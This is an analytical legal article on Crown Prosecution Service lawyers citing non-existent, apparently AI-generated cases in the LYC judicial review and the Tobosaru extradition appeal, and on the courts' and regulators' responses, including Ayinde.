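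A false proposition attributed to a real case is the hardest of these errors to detect. In *Lawyers and Artificial Intelligence: Avoiding the Pitfalls (2)* (2026), the barrister Gordon Exall calls misleading citations of real cases "more problematic" than hallucinated ones. A database can quickly confirm that a judgment exists. To find out whether it supports a proposition, someone has to read perhaps forty pages, separate the reasons for the decision from passing remarks and rejected arguments, and check that no later court has overruled it. A successful search can even mislead a lawyer in a hurry, who may treat the case's existence as confirmation of everything said about it.

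Lawyers who use automated checking still have to open the judgments, at least for now. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from genuine US court briefs, added case summaries written by language models, and asked AI systems to find the mistakes. Their best system, GPT-5 with access to legal databases, reliably detected non-existent cases and mismatched names. It found 83.2% of the misrepresented decisions but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. The overall scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were mistaken, so a lawyer who used it would also have to open many judgments that were cited correctly.

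## Why the court held that the error made no difference

LYC had to show that the decision to continue his prosecution was unlawful, not just that *R v J* did not exist. Judges rarely find any decision to prosecute unlawful. Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall considered the law stated in the written record separately from the case cited for it. They rejected every criticism of that statement of the law, and so held that the false citation did not matter.

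### How rarely courts overturn decisions to prosecute

The courts' modern approach comes from *Corner House*, a 2008 House of Lords decision about the Serious Fraud Office's choice to end a corruption investigation. Lord Bingham explained that Parliament has given these powers, in very broad terms, to particular officials and nobody else. He also listed limits on the officials, which the High Court quoted in *R (E, S and R) v The Director of Public Prosecutions* (2011). The officials must, among other things, act in good faith, judge the relevant material objectively and make no mistake about the law. LYC's fifth ground depended on that last duty.

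Adults who challenge a decision to prosecute them seldom get a full hearing. In *S v Crown Prosecution Service*, a man asked the High Court to review a 2015 decision to prosecute him for rape, which the CPS had earlier decided not to do. The judges refused permission for the challenge because it was "not remotely arguable" that the reversal was irrational, according to a case summary in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*.

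Children have slightly more scope to challenge a decision to prosecute. In *R v Chief Constable of Kent, ex parte L* (1991), Lord Justice Watkins said that the court could step in if a prosecutor had ignored a settled policy of the DPP or clearly gone against it, such as the policy of cautioning young offenders instead of prosecuting them. He said juveniles were "in a special position", but expected few of their challenges to succeed. The CPS now has far more written policy on children than on most adult suspects, so a child's lawyers have more policy to test a decision against.

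Later judges have kept that opening narrow. The New Law Journal's *Criminal Litigation* (2007) summarises a claim by several juveniles whom South Yorkshire Police had charged instead of giving them a final warning. The court said it should intervene only if the decision clearly resulted from a departure from the guidance that had no rational explanation, and even then it could decline to act.

A 2014 case was closer to LYC's. The CPS had decided to prosecute a boy, CM, for sexual activity with an eight-year-old when he was 10. It had first offered him a conditional caution, but he denied the allegations and so could not accept one. By the time of the hearing he was 12 and receiving therapy in a residential home. The Youth Justice Legal Centre reports in *Challenging the decision to prosecute a 10 year old* that he lost his challenge. But the court accepted that in a child's case the CPS cannot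 rely on a realistic prospect of conviction alone and must also consider its policy of keeping children out of the criminal courts where possible.

Courts show the same restraint when a prosecutor decides not to prosecute a child. In *R (Joseph) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022), a specialist prosecutor had enough evidence to charge a suspect with manslaughter over a death that occurred when the suspect was 14, but decided that a prosecution would not be in the public interest. The High Court dismissed the challenge. Lord Justice Popplewell called such decisions "polycentric", meaning that they involve many considerations that affect one another. A New Law Journal article welcomed the ruling as a victory for "common sense and compassion". If judges defer to prosecutors in a case like *Joseph*, they can hardly refuse to do so when a prosecutor decides to prosecute.

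### A child who won

The 2011 case is a rare success, and its facts resemble LYC's. Police found an online video of a 12-year-old girl sexually abusing her sisters, aged three and two. She said a man had groomed her over the internet and threatened her into doing it. A group of professionals from social services, the NSPCC (a children's charity), the police and other bodies reported to the CPS on how to proceed. It warned that none of the three sisters could have therapy while a prosecution continued, and that the delay would harm their recovery. Within the group, only the police thought their plan to treat her as an offender would be in her best interests.

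The prosecutor decided to charge the girl anyway. In the letter explaining her decision, the prosecutor wrote that she had "considered" the report, but she mentioned only that the parents were likely to react with hostility. Under CPS guidance, she was supposed to take full account of other agencies' views and of a prosecution's effect on the victims.

Lord Justice Munby could not tell from the letter how she had treated the rest of the report. She might have overlooked the group's views, thought them irrelevant, disagreed with them, or accepted them but decided that other factors mattered more. He quashed (cancelled) the decision. Two later CPS reviews, one by an acting Chief Crown Prosecutor, did not save it because neither dealt with the report's warnings.

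LYC's lawyers also complained that the CPS had given too little weight to professional opinion, and the High Court's July order notes that he was himself a victim of a sexual offence in parts of the incident. But judges leave it to the prosecutor to decide how much weight to give evidence, so this complaint is harder to win than one that the prosecutor never engaged with the evidence. The 2011 ruling also suggests that the Chief Crown Prosecutor's confirmation in April would not have saved LYC's prosecution if the first decision had been unlawful and the confirmation had not corrected the error.

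Defendants should normally raise complaints about a prosecution in the criminal court. But the girl's sisters had joined the claim as victims and had no right to be heard there, so Munby kept all the claims together in the High Court. He left open whether he would have heard the girl's claim on its own.

Public bodies can lose cases over guidance in other fields too. In September 2026 the Administrative Court ruled against Warwickshire Police for refusing to delete a record of an allegation against an autistic boy who was eight at the time. The Administrative Court Blog's *The limits of police record retention* (2026) reports that the force had misapplied the relevant guidance, breached the boy's right to private life and discriminated against him because of his disability. The case was about keeping a record, so the special restraint that courts show over prosecutions did not apply.

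### What *R v JTB* decided

The prosecutor said she had meant to cite *R v JTB*, which concerns *doli incapax*, Latin for "incapable of wrong". The age of criminal responsibility in England and Wales is 10. For centuries, the courts presumed that a child aged 10 to 13 did not know that their act was seriously wrong, rather than just naughty. Prosecutors had to prove that the child did know, and could not rely on the act alone.

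This could lead to awkward arguments about evidence. The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association records that in *G (A Minor) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1997), a 12-year-old was charged with a sexual offence. The court had to decide whether prosecutors could use an earlier incident, for which the child had not been prosecuted, to show that the child understood the offence was wrong.

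Two years earlier, in *C (A Minor) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the House of Lords had considered changing the rule. Counsel suggested a compromise under which the child would have to produce some evidence of not understanding, and the prosecution would then have to prove that the child did understand. The Lords kept the presumption and left any reform to Parliament.

Section 34 of the Crime and Disorder Act 1998 abolished the "rebuttable presumption" that a child of 10 or over cannot commit an offence. The wording left it unclear whether Parliament had removed only the presumption. If so, a child might still be able to raise lack of understanding as a defence, much as counsel had proposed in 1995. A minister had told Parliament that a child with genuine learning difficulties might be able to do so.

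JTB's lawyers relied on this reading. He was 12 at the time of the sexual offences and had told the police he did not think he was doing anything wrong. In 2009 the House of Lords rejected the argument unanimously. It looked at the government's proposals leading up to the Act and concluded that Parliament had meant to abolish the defence along with the presumption.

For LYC, this meant that the prosecution did not have to prove that he knew at age 11 that the alleged act was seriously wrong, and he could not defend himself by showing that he didn't. *JTB* is therefore a sensible case to cite in a decision about a child of his age, but it settles a question about criminal responsibility, not when prosecuting a child is in the public interest or how much weight to give a psychologist's opinion. If the written record attributed principles of that kind to *R v J*, the prosecutor could not have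 taken them from *JTB*, as LYC's lawyers contended. No press account lists the principles, so it is impossible to say how many *JTB* could support.

The abolition of *doli incapax* also makes the prosecutor's decision more important, because few defences are available and the public interest stage is one of the few points at which anyone asks whether a child of 11 should be on trial at all. On a charge of rape of a child under 13, the prosecution does not have to prove a lack of consent, and a mistaken belief that the child was older is no defence. In *R v G* (2008), a 15-year-old convicted of a sexual offence with a 12-year-old girl argued that the proceedings had breached his right to private life, but the House of Lords ruled against him by a majority. In the same year, the High Court held that the CPS had not acted perversely in charging a young offender with rape of a child under 13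 rather than a lesser offence, according to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's *Tolhurst v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2008).

### The five grounds

Bot Mutiny gives the result on each of LYC's five grounds:

| Ground | Complaint | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Part of the original claim about relevant factors and procedure | Granted | Dismissed |
| 3 | Part of the original claim | Refused | LYC accepted that disclosure had overtaken it |
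| 4 | Part of the original claim | Refused | Unarguable |
| 5 | The principles attributed to *R v J* were not in *JTB*, were wrong in law and went against CPS guidance | Refused | Unarguable, and not added to the claim |

Press reports do not match the original complaints to numbered grounds. Since the disclosure of a document was enough to dispose of ground 3, that ground was probably about missing reasons or something the CPS appeared not to have considered.

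Reports also omit the judges' reasons for dismissing grounds 1 and 2. Rose's article for Legal Futures, a news site about the legal profession, has the fullest published extracts on ground 5, and the analysis below relies on them.

The judges found the fifth ground unarguable partly because they had already dealt with most of it. On the principles that LYC's barrister disputed, they wrote that they had "already explained why we reject the criticisms", so they must have examined that law earlier in the judgment, under one or more of the other grounds. The only new element in the fifth ground was that the prosecutor had attributed the law to a case that did not exist.

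### The test for ground 5

According to Rose's extracts, LYC's barrister accepted that the question was whether any principle drawn from *R v J* "was wrong in law (or contrary to CPS guidance)". After that concession, she could not argue that relying on a non-existent case was unlawful in itself. Judges usually give less weight to a point that one side conceded than to one that both sides argued, so a later claimant could still raise it.

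The test applies differently depending on whether a principle is uncontroversial, disputed but correct, or wrong. The examples here are invented because the actual principles are unreported.

Suppose the record cited *R v J* for the undisputed rule that a child of 10 or over can be guilty of a crime. The prosecutor could replace the citation with section 34 of the 1998 Act, or delete it, without changing the legal basis of her decision. Several of the principles in the real record were also undisputed and did not depend on the cases cited for them.

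The judges evidently regarded all the principles that LYC's barrister criticised as correct rules for which the prosecutor had cited worthless sources. For example, if the record stated that the seriousness of an offence can outweigh a suspect's young age, LYC's lawyers might object that this gives too little protection to an 11-year-old. The judges would find the same rule in the CPS's Code and reject the objection.

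The result could have been different if the record had stated that a prosecutor with enough evidence must always prosecute a child for rape. That statement would have contradicted both the court's reasoning in CM's case and the Code, which requires a separate decision on the public interest. LYC would have had a strong argument that the prosecutor had misunderstood her task. He would have had the same argument if she had misread a genuine judgment or cited nothing at all.

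On this test, a false citation never makes a decision unlawful by itself. A lawyer who finds one has good reason to examine the law stated alongside it, but whether a challenge succeeds depends on that law.

### Whether an invented source spoils the reasoning

The obvious objection is that the prosecutor did not reason properly, even if someone else could defend her conclusion. She wrongly believed that the Court of Appeal had recently ruled on the subject. A binding decision would have given her confidence, and perhaps a reason to stop looking. The 2011 ruling gives this objection some support, because Munby cancelled the decision to prosecute the girl over gaps in the prosecutor's reasoning in that case, although he did not rule that prosecuting her would have been wrong.

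Courts do correct some factual mistakes. In February 2026 the High Court quashed a refusal of legal aid that Solicitors Journal's *EB v Director of Legal Aid Casework* describes as "riddled with factual errors". The journal's *CHD v Secretary of State for Defence* reports a similar result for an Afghan man whom the government had refused to relocate to Britain.

In *E v Home Secretary*, a 2004 asylum case, the Court of Appeal set out when a factual mistake can make a decision unlawful. The decision-maker must have been wrong about an existing fact, which can include whether certain evidence was available. The true position must be uncontentious and easy to verify. The claimant must not have caused the mistake, and it must have played a material, though not necessarily decisive, part in the reasoning.

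LYC could have met most of these conditions. Both sides agreed that *R v J* did not exist, anyone could verify this, and he had no part in the mistake. It is much less clear that the mistake was material, because a prosecutor who knew the correct law would have applied the same rules without *R v J*. The CPS could also reply that what English courts have decided is a question of law, so the rule about factual mistakes does not apply. Ground 5, as the judges summarised it, attacked the principles themselves and did not argue that there had been a factual mistake.

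In judicial review, the court considers whether a decision was lawful, and a decision that applies the right rules is lawful even if its references are wrong. If judges quashed decisions for bad references alone, the CPS could correct the citation, repeat the same reasoning and reach the same result a few weeks later. For LYC, the only effect would have been a longer wait for trial, and the other children in the case would have waited longer too.

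Judges also try not to read officials' reasons too harshly. In the 2011 case, Munby accepted Lord Hoffmann's advice to assume that decision-makers know how to do their job unless they have shown otherwise. That assumption helps the CPS less here, because a prosecutor who cites a judgment she cannot have read has given the court some reason to doubt her research. Judges could fairly examine the rest of her legal reasoning more closely as a result, and LYC's judges did examine the principles that his barrister challenged.

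The reply is convincing for general rules of law. A correct statement about the age of criminal responsibility is still correct if its footnote is false. The reply is weaker when a lawyer uses a case as an example. Suppose an AI search summary had stated that in *R v J* the Court of Appeal approved the prosecution of an 11-year-old for a similar offence, despite advice from social workers. A prosecutor who read that might give less weight to the social workers' advice in the present case. The invented facts could then have affected the decision even if every rule of law in the record was correct, so checking only the rules would not detect that effect.

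Nothing published about the record suggests that the prosecutor compared LYC with the invented child in *R v J*. The judges referred to principles, not to the facts of the supposed case. On that basis, they were probably right that the error made no difference, though LYC's barrister would have had a better argument if the record had made such a comparison.

### The "highly likely" rule

Under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, the "highly likely" test described earlier applies at the end of a case as well as at the permission stage. Even when the claimant has proved that the public body acted unlawfully, the High Court must refuse a remedy if the outcome was highly likely to have been substantially the same anyway, unless there are reasons of exceptional public interest to grant one.

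Parliament added both rules in 2015. Before then, judges generally refused a remedy on this basis only if the result would inevitably have been the same. The girl in the 2011 case therefore benefited from a test that was harder for the CPS to meet than the current one.

The judges in LYC's case do not appear to have relied on the newer rule, section 31(2A). They asked whether the error mattered "for the outcome", but they meant the outcome of his legal challenge. Section 31(2A) concerns the outcome of the original decision, which here means whether the CPS would still have prosecuted him. Rose, Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes do not mention the rule in their accounts of the judgment, and the quoted reasoning on ground 5 does not depend on it. The judges rejected the criticisms of the law, so they had no unlawful conduct to disregard and did not need to predict what a better-informed prosecutor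 would have done.

The rule would have mattered if one of the principles had been wrong. If, for example, the record had stated that prosecutors must always prosecute a child for rape when they have enough evidence, the CPS would have argued that it was highly likely to prosecute anyway because the charge was serious and the alleged victim was seven. LYC would have replied that the prosecutor had skipped the public interest stage, and that the professionals' opinions might have changed her mind if she had weighed them properly.

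To decide between them, the judges would have had to predict the result of a decision the prosecutor had never properly made. The Court of Appeal has warned judges applying section 31(2A) against taking the decision themselves, and the risk of doing so is greatest in a finely balanced case about a child. If the CPS had succeeded on that point, LYC could still have argued that a state prosecutor's reliance on a non-existent case was a matter of exceptional public interest.

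## The earlier extradition case and the CPS's own checks

On 8 July, less than four months before the judgment in LYC's case, another High Court judge, Mr Justice Sweeting (2026), described how the CPS came to cite two non-existent cases in an extradition appeal, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*. By then the CPS had investigated the mistake, told the court that it had passed the lessons on to its staff, and concluded that the risk of another was low. In a twelve-paragraph postscript to his judgment, Sweeting gave far more detail about the error than the judges in LYC's case did, including the CPS's explanation and a correction that the CPS later had to make to it.

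### The extradition appeals

When a foreign court asks for someone's extradition from England, the CPS usually acts as that court's lawyer. In *Tobosaru*, it acted for two Romanian courts. One wanted Andreea-Maria Tobosaru, aged 27, to serve four months in prison for selling fireworks without a licence. The other wanted Ionut-Andrei Tofan to serve sentences under two warrants. The dispute in his case was about the shorter sentence, five months for offences including cigarette smuggling.

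Under the Extradition Act 2003, a person already sentenced by a foreign court can be extradited only if the sentence is at least four months and the conduct would also be a crime in this country. Tobosaru had received three months for each of two offences, which the Romanian court merged into a four-month sentence. Of the fireworks she sold, only a box of 20 "Black Widow" firecrackers would have made her guilty of an offence in England and Wales, and the Romanian offence that included them had carried three months. Tofan's five-month sentence combined terms of two and three months. Lawyers for both argued that the judge should look at each offence separately, in which case none of the terms was long enough.

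The House of Lords had rejected that approach in *Pilecki v Poland*, reported in 2008, and told judges to ask whether the sentence for the conduct as a whole reached four months. The appellants' lawyers replied that *Pilecki* was no longer good law because it depended on a principle of EU law. The Supreme Court had held in 2012, in the case of the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, that this principle did not apply. The CPS could therefore strengthen its position by showing that judges had continued to apply *Pilecki* after 2012.

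It appeared to do so in its grounds of opposition, the document in which it set out why the appeals should fail, dated 3 June 2025. The authorities it cited for the continued use of *Pilecki* included these two:

- *Vlad v Romania* [2017] EWHC 2060 (Admin)
- *Jeziorski v Poland* [2019] EWHC 3885 (Admin)

Neither case exists. They would have been very useful as apparent evidence that High Court judges were still following *Pilecki* five and seven years after the Assange decision.

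The names would not have alerted an extradition lawyer, because extradition cases usually pair a surname with a country, as in *Horbacz v Poland* and *Tega v Romania*, two genuine cases in the same appeal. The numbers would not have helped much either. All parts of the High Court share one sequence, so its numbers run much higher than those of the Court of Appeal's Criminal Division. The judgment in LYC's case, on 29 October 2026, was number 2778, and at that pace the sequence would reach about 3,360 by the end of December. By that rough standard, 2060 is ordinary and 3885 is somewhat high, but not high enough to reject without a search. The invented *R v J* was cruder, with a number about twice as high as its court could have reached.

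Sweeting dismissed both appeals without needing either case. As Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* explains, he held that *Pilecki* rests on a domestic presumption that courts should respect the judicial acts of a state requesting extradition. The presumption is older than the EU rules and survived the Assange decision. He also relied on a real Supreme Court judgment from 2025 that had considered the total sentence. The CPS had therefore cited invented cases in support of a correct legal position, as the prosecutor in LYC's case would do the following April.

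### From one document to the next

On 12 June 2025, nine days after the CPS prepared its grounds of opposition, junior counsel for the Romanian courts prepared a further document, headed "Respondent Submissions", which contained the same two citations. (Junior counsel is a barrister who is not a King's Counsel, and may be quite experienced.) The High Court had given its *Ayinde* judgment on lawyers' use of AI six days earlier, so the barrister had a recent reason to check the citations.

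Both documents were before the court when Mrs Justice Williams gave permission to appeal on 18 September, without a hearing. No one had noticed the false citations by then. They did not stop the appeals from going ahead at that stage, but they could have done more damage if she had doubted whether *Pilecki* was still good law and had taken the two cases as proof that it was.

Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* quotes a commentary on this copying by Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks AI hallucinations in court cases. He wrote that an error can quickly become embedded in a case, and that later readers may assume someone has checked an authority "simply because it has appeared more than once". He added that the consequences are significant when the state does this in proceedings that affect a person's liberty.

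Lee is right about the risk. A judge who sees the same authority in a CPS lawyer's document and then in a barrister's has some reason to think that two lawyers have read it. But if the barrister took it from the CPS lawyer, the second document adds no evidence that anyone has read it. Each reader can reasonably trust the person before them, so several professionals handle a citation without any of them opening the case. Something similar may have happened to LYC's written record, which a Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed six days after the prosecutor compiled it.

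On 2 February 2026, eight days before the hearing, junior and leading counsel for the CPS side filed a skeleton argument, the written outline on which barristers base their oral submissions. It did not rely on *Vlad* or *Jeziorski*, which earlier documents had cited. Counsel did not tell the court that the two cases did not exist, although people acting for the Romanian courts knew this by then. The earlier documents remained on the court's file, uncorrected.

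### Who noticed first

The appellants' lawyers had searched the usual legal databases and could not find either case. They emailed the CPS on 3 February, sent a letter on 5 February, and alerted the court. The CPS admitted the error the following day, apologised, and told them it had not intended to mislead the court. On 9 February the two barristers for the Romanian courts confirmed in a note to the judge that the cases did not exist. They also apologised and told him that senior people at the CPS were considering the matter.

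At the hearing the next day, Sweeting therefore understood that the opposing side had found an error that everyone acting for the Romanian courts had missed. A Chief Crown Prosecutor gave the same account in a letter dated 3 March.

The CPS's account was wrong. Junior counsel had also been unable to find the cases, and had raised this with the CPS shortly before the appellants' lawyers did. This emerged only after Sweeting circulated a draft of his judgment, which repeated the CPS's version. Judges normally send drafts to the lawyers in confidence before publication so that they can point out mistakes. On 9 June the CPS corrected its account in another letter and apologised again. The Law Gazette reported that the High Court had accepted two apologies.

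The wrong account was unfair to junior counsel, who had copied the citations in June 2025 but did eventually check them. In its March letter, the CPS had told the court that it would raise with counsel their failure to notice the error. The account also made the skeleton argument's silence about the error look innocent, because it implied that nobody acting for the Romanian courts had noticed the error before 3 February. Junior counsel had noticed it, and the judgment does not explain why the skeleton argument left it out. Sweeting did not give the date on which junior counsel warned the CPS, and he accepted the CPS's assurance that there had been no attempt to mislead.

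This is also a reason to be cautious about the CPS's internal review. The review was meant to establish how the error had happened, but the letter reporting its results left out a warning that the CPS had received from its own barrister. Speaking to the barrister would probably have been enough to discover the warning. The omission went uncorrected for fourteen weeks, until the draft judgment gave the lawyers a reason to reread the account. Most internal reviews do not receive that kind of outside check, and the CPS has not published this one.

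### The CPS's explanation and remedies

In the March letter, the CPS accepted that the citations were "likely to have originated from the use of artificial intelligence", but it said the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer had not properly checked the document before filing it and sending it to the other side. It called the episode an isolated incident.

This is a fair statement of who was responsible, but it is less helpful in explaining why the error happened. Senior managers considered the lawyer's other work good, so general carelessness does not seem to be the cause. The lawyer may have been short of time, or may have believed that the AI system had already searched a legal database. Each problem would need a different remedy, and it is not clear from the judgment which one the CPS had.

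The judgment does not identify the AI system either. The Law Gazette wrote that the CPS had been "caught using artificial intelligence to compose court documents", but the CPS's admission covered only the origin of two citations. A lawyer could have obtained them from a public chatbot, an AI search summary or software that the CPS provides. The CPS can change the settings of its own software or withdraw it, but it can only block access to a public website or tell staff how to use it.

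According to Sweeting, the CPS reported these steps to the court:

- It carried out a full internal review of how the error had happened.
- Senior managers reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar issues.
- It reminded lawyers in its Extradition Unit that, as officers of the court, they must make sure their written submissions are accurate, and it reviewed its internal processes.
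- It circulated the lessons more widely across the organisation.

On the strength of these measures, it concluded that the risk of recurrence was low.

The review of 78 cases is the most substantial item, and it was worth doing because a lawyer who has filed one false citation may have filed others. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the CPS drew. Even if the 78 were a fair sample of the lawyer's work and the managers would have spotted any citation of a non-existent case, finding none would be compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true rate of just under 4%, or about one case in 26. The second assumption is also uncertain, because nobody has published how the managers carried out the review. Unless they looked up every cited case, they could easily have missed a false citation, as the barrister and the permission judge had done.

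The review covered only one lawyer, so it could not show whether colleagues were making the same mistake. The CPS did not tell the court that it had sampled anyone else's work. A CPS spokesperson later described the exercise more broadly, saying in a statement printed in Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* that the CPS had acted partly "to check no other cases were affected". When the CPS issued that statement in July, *R v J* had been in LYC's file for more than two months.

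Sweeting accepted the apology and noted the remedies. The error had come to light before the hearing, so it did not affect the argument or his decision. He recorded it anyway because of the "serious consequences" it might have had in other circumstances. An appellant without a lawyer might not know how to search for a judgment, or might assume that a citation from the state's lawyers must be genuine. Sweeting thought that the growing use of AI in legal work might be "both necessary and beneficial". Legal Futures noted that the ruling did not show him applying the guidance in *Ayinde* on whether a court should take further action.

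### Seven weeks after the letter

The prosecutor in LYC's case compiled the written record on 21 April 2026, seven weeks after the CPS told the court that the risk was low. The judgment in *Tobosaru* was not yet public, so she could not have read about it in the legal press. But she could have known of the danger from *Ayinde*, which had been public since the previous June, or from the lessons the CPS said it had already circulated.

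It is not clear why those lessons did not prevent a second error. They may never have reached her unit, which has little to do with extradition, or she may have received them and not read them. She may also have thought they did not apply to her work, because the reminder to the Extradition Unit was about written submissions to a court and she was writing an internal record that she had no reason to expect a judge to see. And if The Guardian is right that the citation came from an AI search summary, she may not have thought of herself as using AI, so a warning about chatbots would have seemed irrelevant.

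The CPS did not necessarily mislead the court in March, because an honest prediction can be wrong. The reminders may also have prevented other errors that nobody would hear about. Two known incidents, involving different lawyers in different units, are too few to show how often CPS lawyers cite non-existent cases. But they do show that the CPS was wrong to treat the first as a problem with one lawyer's checking. Its assurance may still be sound for that lawyer, and perhaps for the Extradition Unit, but the CPS had much less basis for extending it to the whole organisation.

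The CPS's position is harder to defend after 8 July. By then there was a published judgment about the CPS's false citations, the press had covered it, and the CPS was about to respond to LYC's claim in the same court. An obvious response to *Tobosaru* would have been to require someone to search for every authority in a document before it reached the High Court. The CPS could then have found *R v J* in the written record and explained the error before anyone accused it of anything.

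### The CPS's AI policy and tools

The CPS already had a public position on AI when these errors occurred. In *How the CPS will use Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the same month as the false grounds of opposition, the CPS (2025) promised to uphold "the highest legal and service standards", to use AI ethically to make its work more efficient, and to review its approach regularly as the technology changed.

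These statements of aim would give little practical help to a prosecutor using a search engine. The definition of AI in the same document is more useful. The CPS adopted the definition agreed by the countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or recommendations. This plainly includes AI search summaries, though staff may well not realise that unless someone tells them.

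The CPS has also built AI software that helps staff write letters and emails about prosecutions, as described in its *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, an official record published in August 2025. The technology company NTT Data UK developed the program with the CPS, using OpenAI's GPT-4. The program takes details from the CPS's case management system, chooses a suitable template and produces a first draft in plain English. An employee edits the draft, which must be reviewed and approved before it is sent. About 30 people were using the program in a pilot. Government Transformation's *CPS trials AI tool to transform routine correspondence* reports that officials hoped it would make letters more consistent and reduce errors.

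The program has a narrow job, and the CPS emphasises that it plays no part in decisions about prosecutions. The record shows 230 requests, with about 424,000 tokens going into the model and 20,000 coming out. Each request averaged roughly 1,850 tokens of input and 86 of output, the length of a short paragraph. Nothing links the program to either of the false citations, and a lawyer would have no reason to use it for legal research.

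The record shows that by August 2025 the CPS knew a language model can invent things and had decided to rely on people to catch them. It lists hallucination first among the program's main risks, to be addressed by "human accuracy and quality checks", supported by training, a usage policy and regular audits. By that month, the grounds of opposition with two invented cases had been on the High Court's file for almost three months.

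Human checks are a sensible safeguard for letters, because an employee can catch a wrong hearing date by comparing the draft with the case file, which is on the same system. But nothing in the CPS's own file will show that *Jeziorski v Poland* does not exist, so the reviewer has to search elsewhere. A check that works well for letters can therefore fail for case law, even if equally careful people carry it out. Adding reviewers does not help much if none of them searches a legal database.

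### The response to LYC's case

The CPS's response to LYC's case included an instruction to cite case law from trusted legal sources, as well as the internal review it mentioned to The Guardian.

The instruction addresses the problem better than the reminders after *Tobosaru* because it tells lawyers where to find their cases. A reminder to be accurate does not change what lawyers do if they already believe they are being accurate. The instruction also applies equally to internal records and court submissions, and it works whether or not a lawyer recognises a search summary as AI. A prosecutor who followed it could not have cited *R v J*, since no reliable database contains that case.

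It would not stop a lawyer from citing a real case for something the court never decided. Supervisors also need a way to tell whether staff have complied. The CPS could require a link to the judgment beside each citation, along with the relevant paragraph number. A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirming a decision could then open the link in a few seconds, and a missing link would itself be a warning.

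The new edition of the Director's Guidance on Charging came into force 19 days after the judgment, so most of it was probably written before the judges decided the case. Neither its introduction nor its list of contents mentions AI or legal research. This is not very surprising, because the guidance is mainly about how police and prosecutors share the work of charging, although it also has sections on supervisors and on prosecutors' responsibilities after charge. The DPP can revise the guidance to reflect changes in practice or case law, and a focused change of substance would make it version 7.1.

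A research rule in that guidance would carry more weight than an internal reminder because, according to the introduction, decisions made contrary to the guidance may face legal challenge. LYC's barrister accepted that a false citation was not enough, so she had to argue about whether the principles attributed to *R v J* were wrong. If official guidance had required the prosecutor to verify every authority, LYC could also have argued that the prosecutor had departed from CPS policy. He might still have lost, since the judges could have held that the breach made no difference. But the CPS would have had to explain the research behind the decision as well as defend the law in it, which may be one reason for it to prefer an internal instruction.

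### The two cases compared

The errors did not affect the result of either case, but the CPS's role was different in each. In *Tobosaru* it represented foreign courts, and an independent judge would decide whether its argument was right, whereas in LYC's case it was making the decision itself.

| | *Tobosaru* | LYC's case |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases | *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland* | *R v J* |
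| Document | CPS grounds of opposition, then junior counsel's submissions, both before the High Court | Internal written record of a decision to prosecute, later disclosed as evidence |
| Source of the error | Probably AI, as the CPS accepted; system not named | Internet research, according to the CPS; an AI search summary, according to The Guardian |
| Who found it | Junior counsel for the CPS's side, then separately the appellants' lawyers | Probably LYC's lawyers |
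| Time before discovery | About eight months | Almost six months |
| Explanation | The reviewing lawyer did not check the document properly | The prosecutor had meant to cite *R v JTB* |
| Effect on the result | None: the judge did not rely on the cases | None: the judges rejected the criticisms of the principles |
| Response of the court | Accepted the apology and recorded the error in a postscript | Called the explanation "unsatisfactory"; indicated no further action |
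| Response of the CPS | Internal review, check of 78 cases, reminders and wider circulation of lessons | Internal review and an instruction to use trusted legal sources |

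## What courts and regulators can do about false citations

Neither of the CPS's errors led to a reported sanction. Yet in June 2025 the High Court had warned in *Ayinde* that public criticism alone would rarely be enough when a lawyer puts false material before a court. Dame Victoria Sharp, then President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson dealt with two cases of false citations together. Their judgment sets out what a court can do to a lawyer who cites a non-existent case, so it is the natural standard for judging how the courts treated the CPS.

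### The duty not to mislead the court

Judges depend on lawyers to state the law accurately because they cannot look up every authority in every case. Professional regulators have put this duty into written rules. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, forbids them to knowingly or recklessly mislead a court or anyone else. A barrister who cites a case without caring whether it exists can therefore break the rule without knowing that the case is false. Barristers must also work competently and may not draft arguments they do not consider properly arguable.

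The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has similar rules for solicitors. Solicitors must not mislead the court or others, even by leaving something out, and must not waste the court's time. They also remain accountable for work that others do for them.

Crown prosecutors are barristers or solicitors, and the same rules apply to them when they work for the CPS. The main practical difference is that the CPS is not a law firm. The SRA regulates law firms as well as individual solicitors, but a complaint to a regulator about a Crown prosecutor would concern the prosecutor personally.

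In *Ayinde*, the judges said these duties require lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against an authoritative source before using them in their professional work. The judges mentioned advising clients and appearing in court only as examples, so the duty also covers a prosecutor who is deciding whether to continue a case against a child, even if she expects no judge to read her reasons.

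Lawyers who work behind the scenes may owe the duty too. The law firm CMS discusses a High Court case about a non-existent Court of Appeal decision in *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*. The judge examined the documents' properties and the role of people paid by the task, and inferred that "unidentified lawyers, or AI, or both" had helped. According to CMS, a solicitor who contributes to a court document in any way owes a duty to the court, and risks a finding of misconduct or contempt if the document contains false authorities.

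### The two cases in *Ayinde*

Mr Ayinde had sued the London Borough of Haringey for failing to house him while it reviewed a decision that he was not in priority need. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him, and a pupil (trainee) barrister drafted his grounds. She cited five cases that do not exist. One was *R (El Gendi) v Camden LBC* [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), but that neutral citation belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that a statute required the council to provide accommodation during the review, when the statute only allowed it to.

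The council's solicitor wrote in February 2025 that he could not find the cases. The law centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies, but she did not provide them. In March it replied to the council using her wording, referring to "cosmetic errors" and declining to explain them.

Mr Justice Ritchie heard the council's application for costs in April. The barrister told him she had copied the *El Gendi* reference from her own list of cases. He rejected this because a list built from real research could not have included a case that does not exist. He ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and required a referral to both regulators. The case then went to Sharp and Johnson under the High Court's power to enforce the duties lawyers owe it, known as the *Hamid* jurisdiction after a 2012 case.

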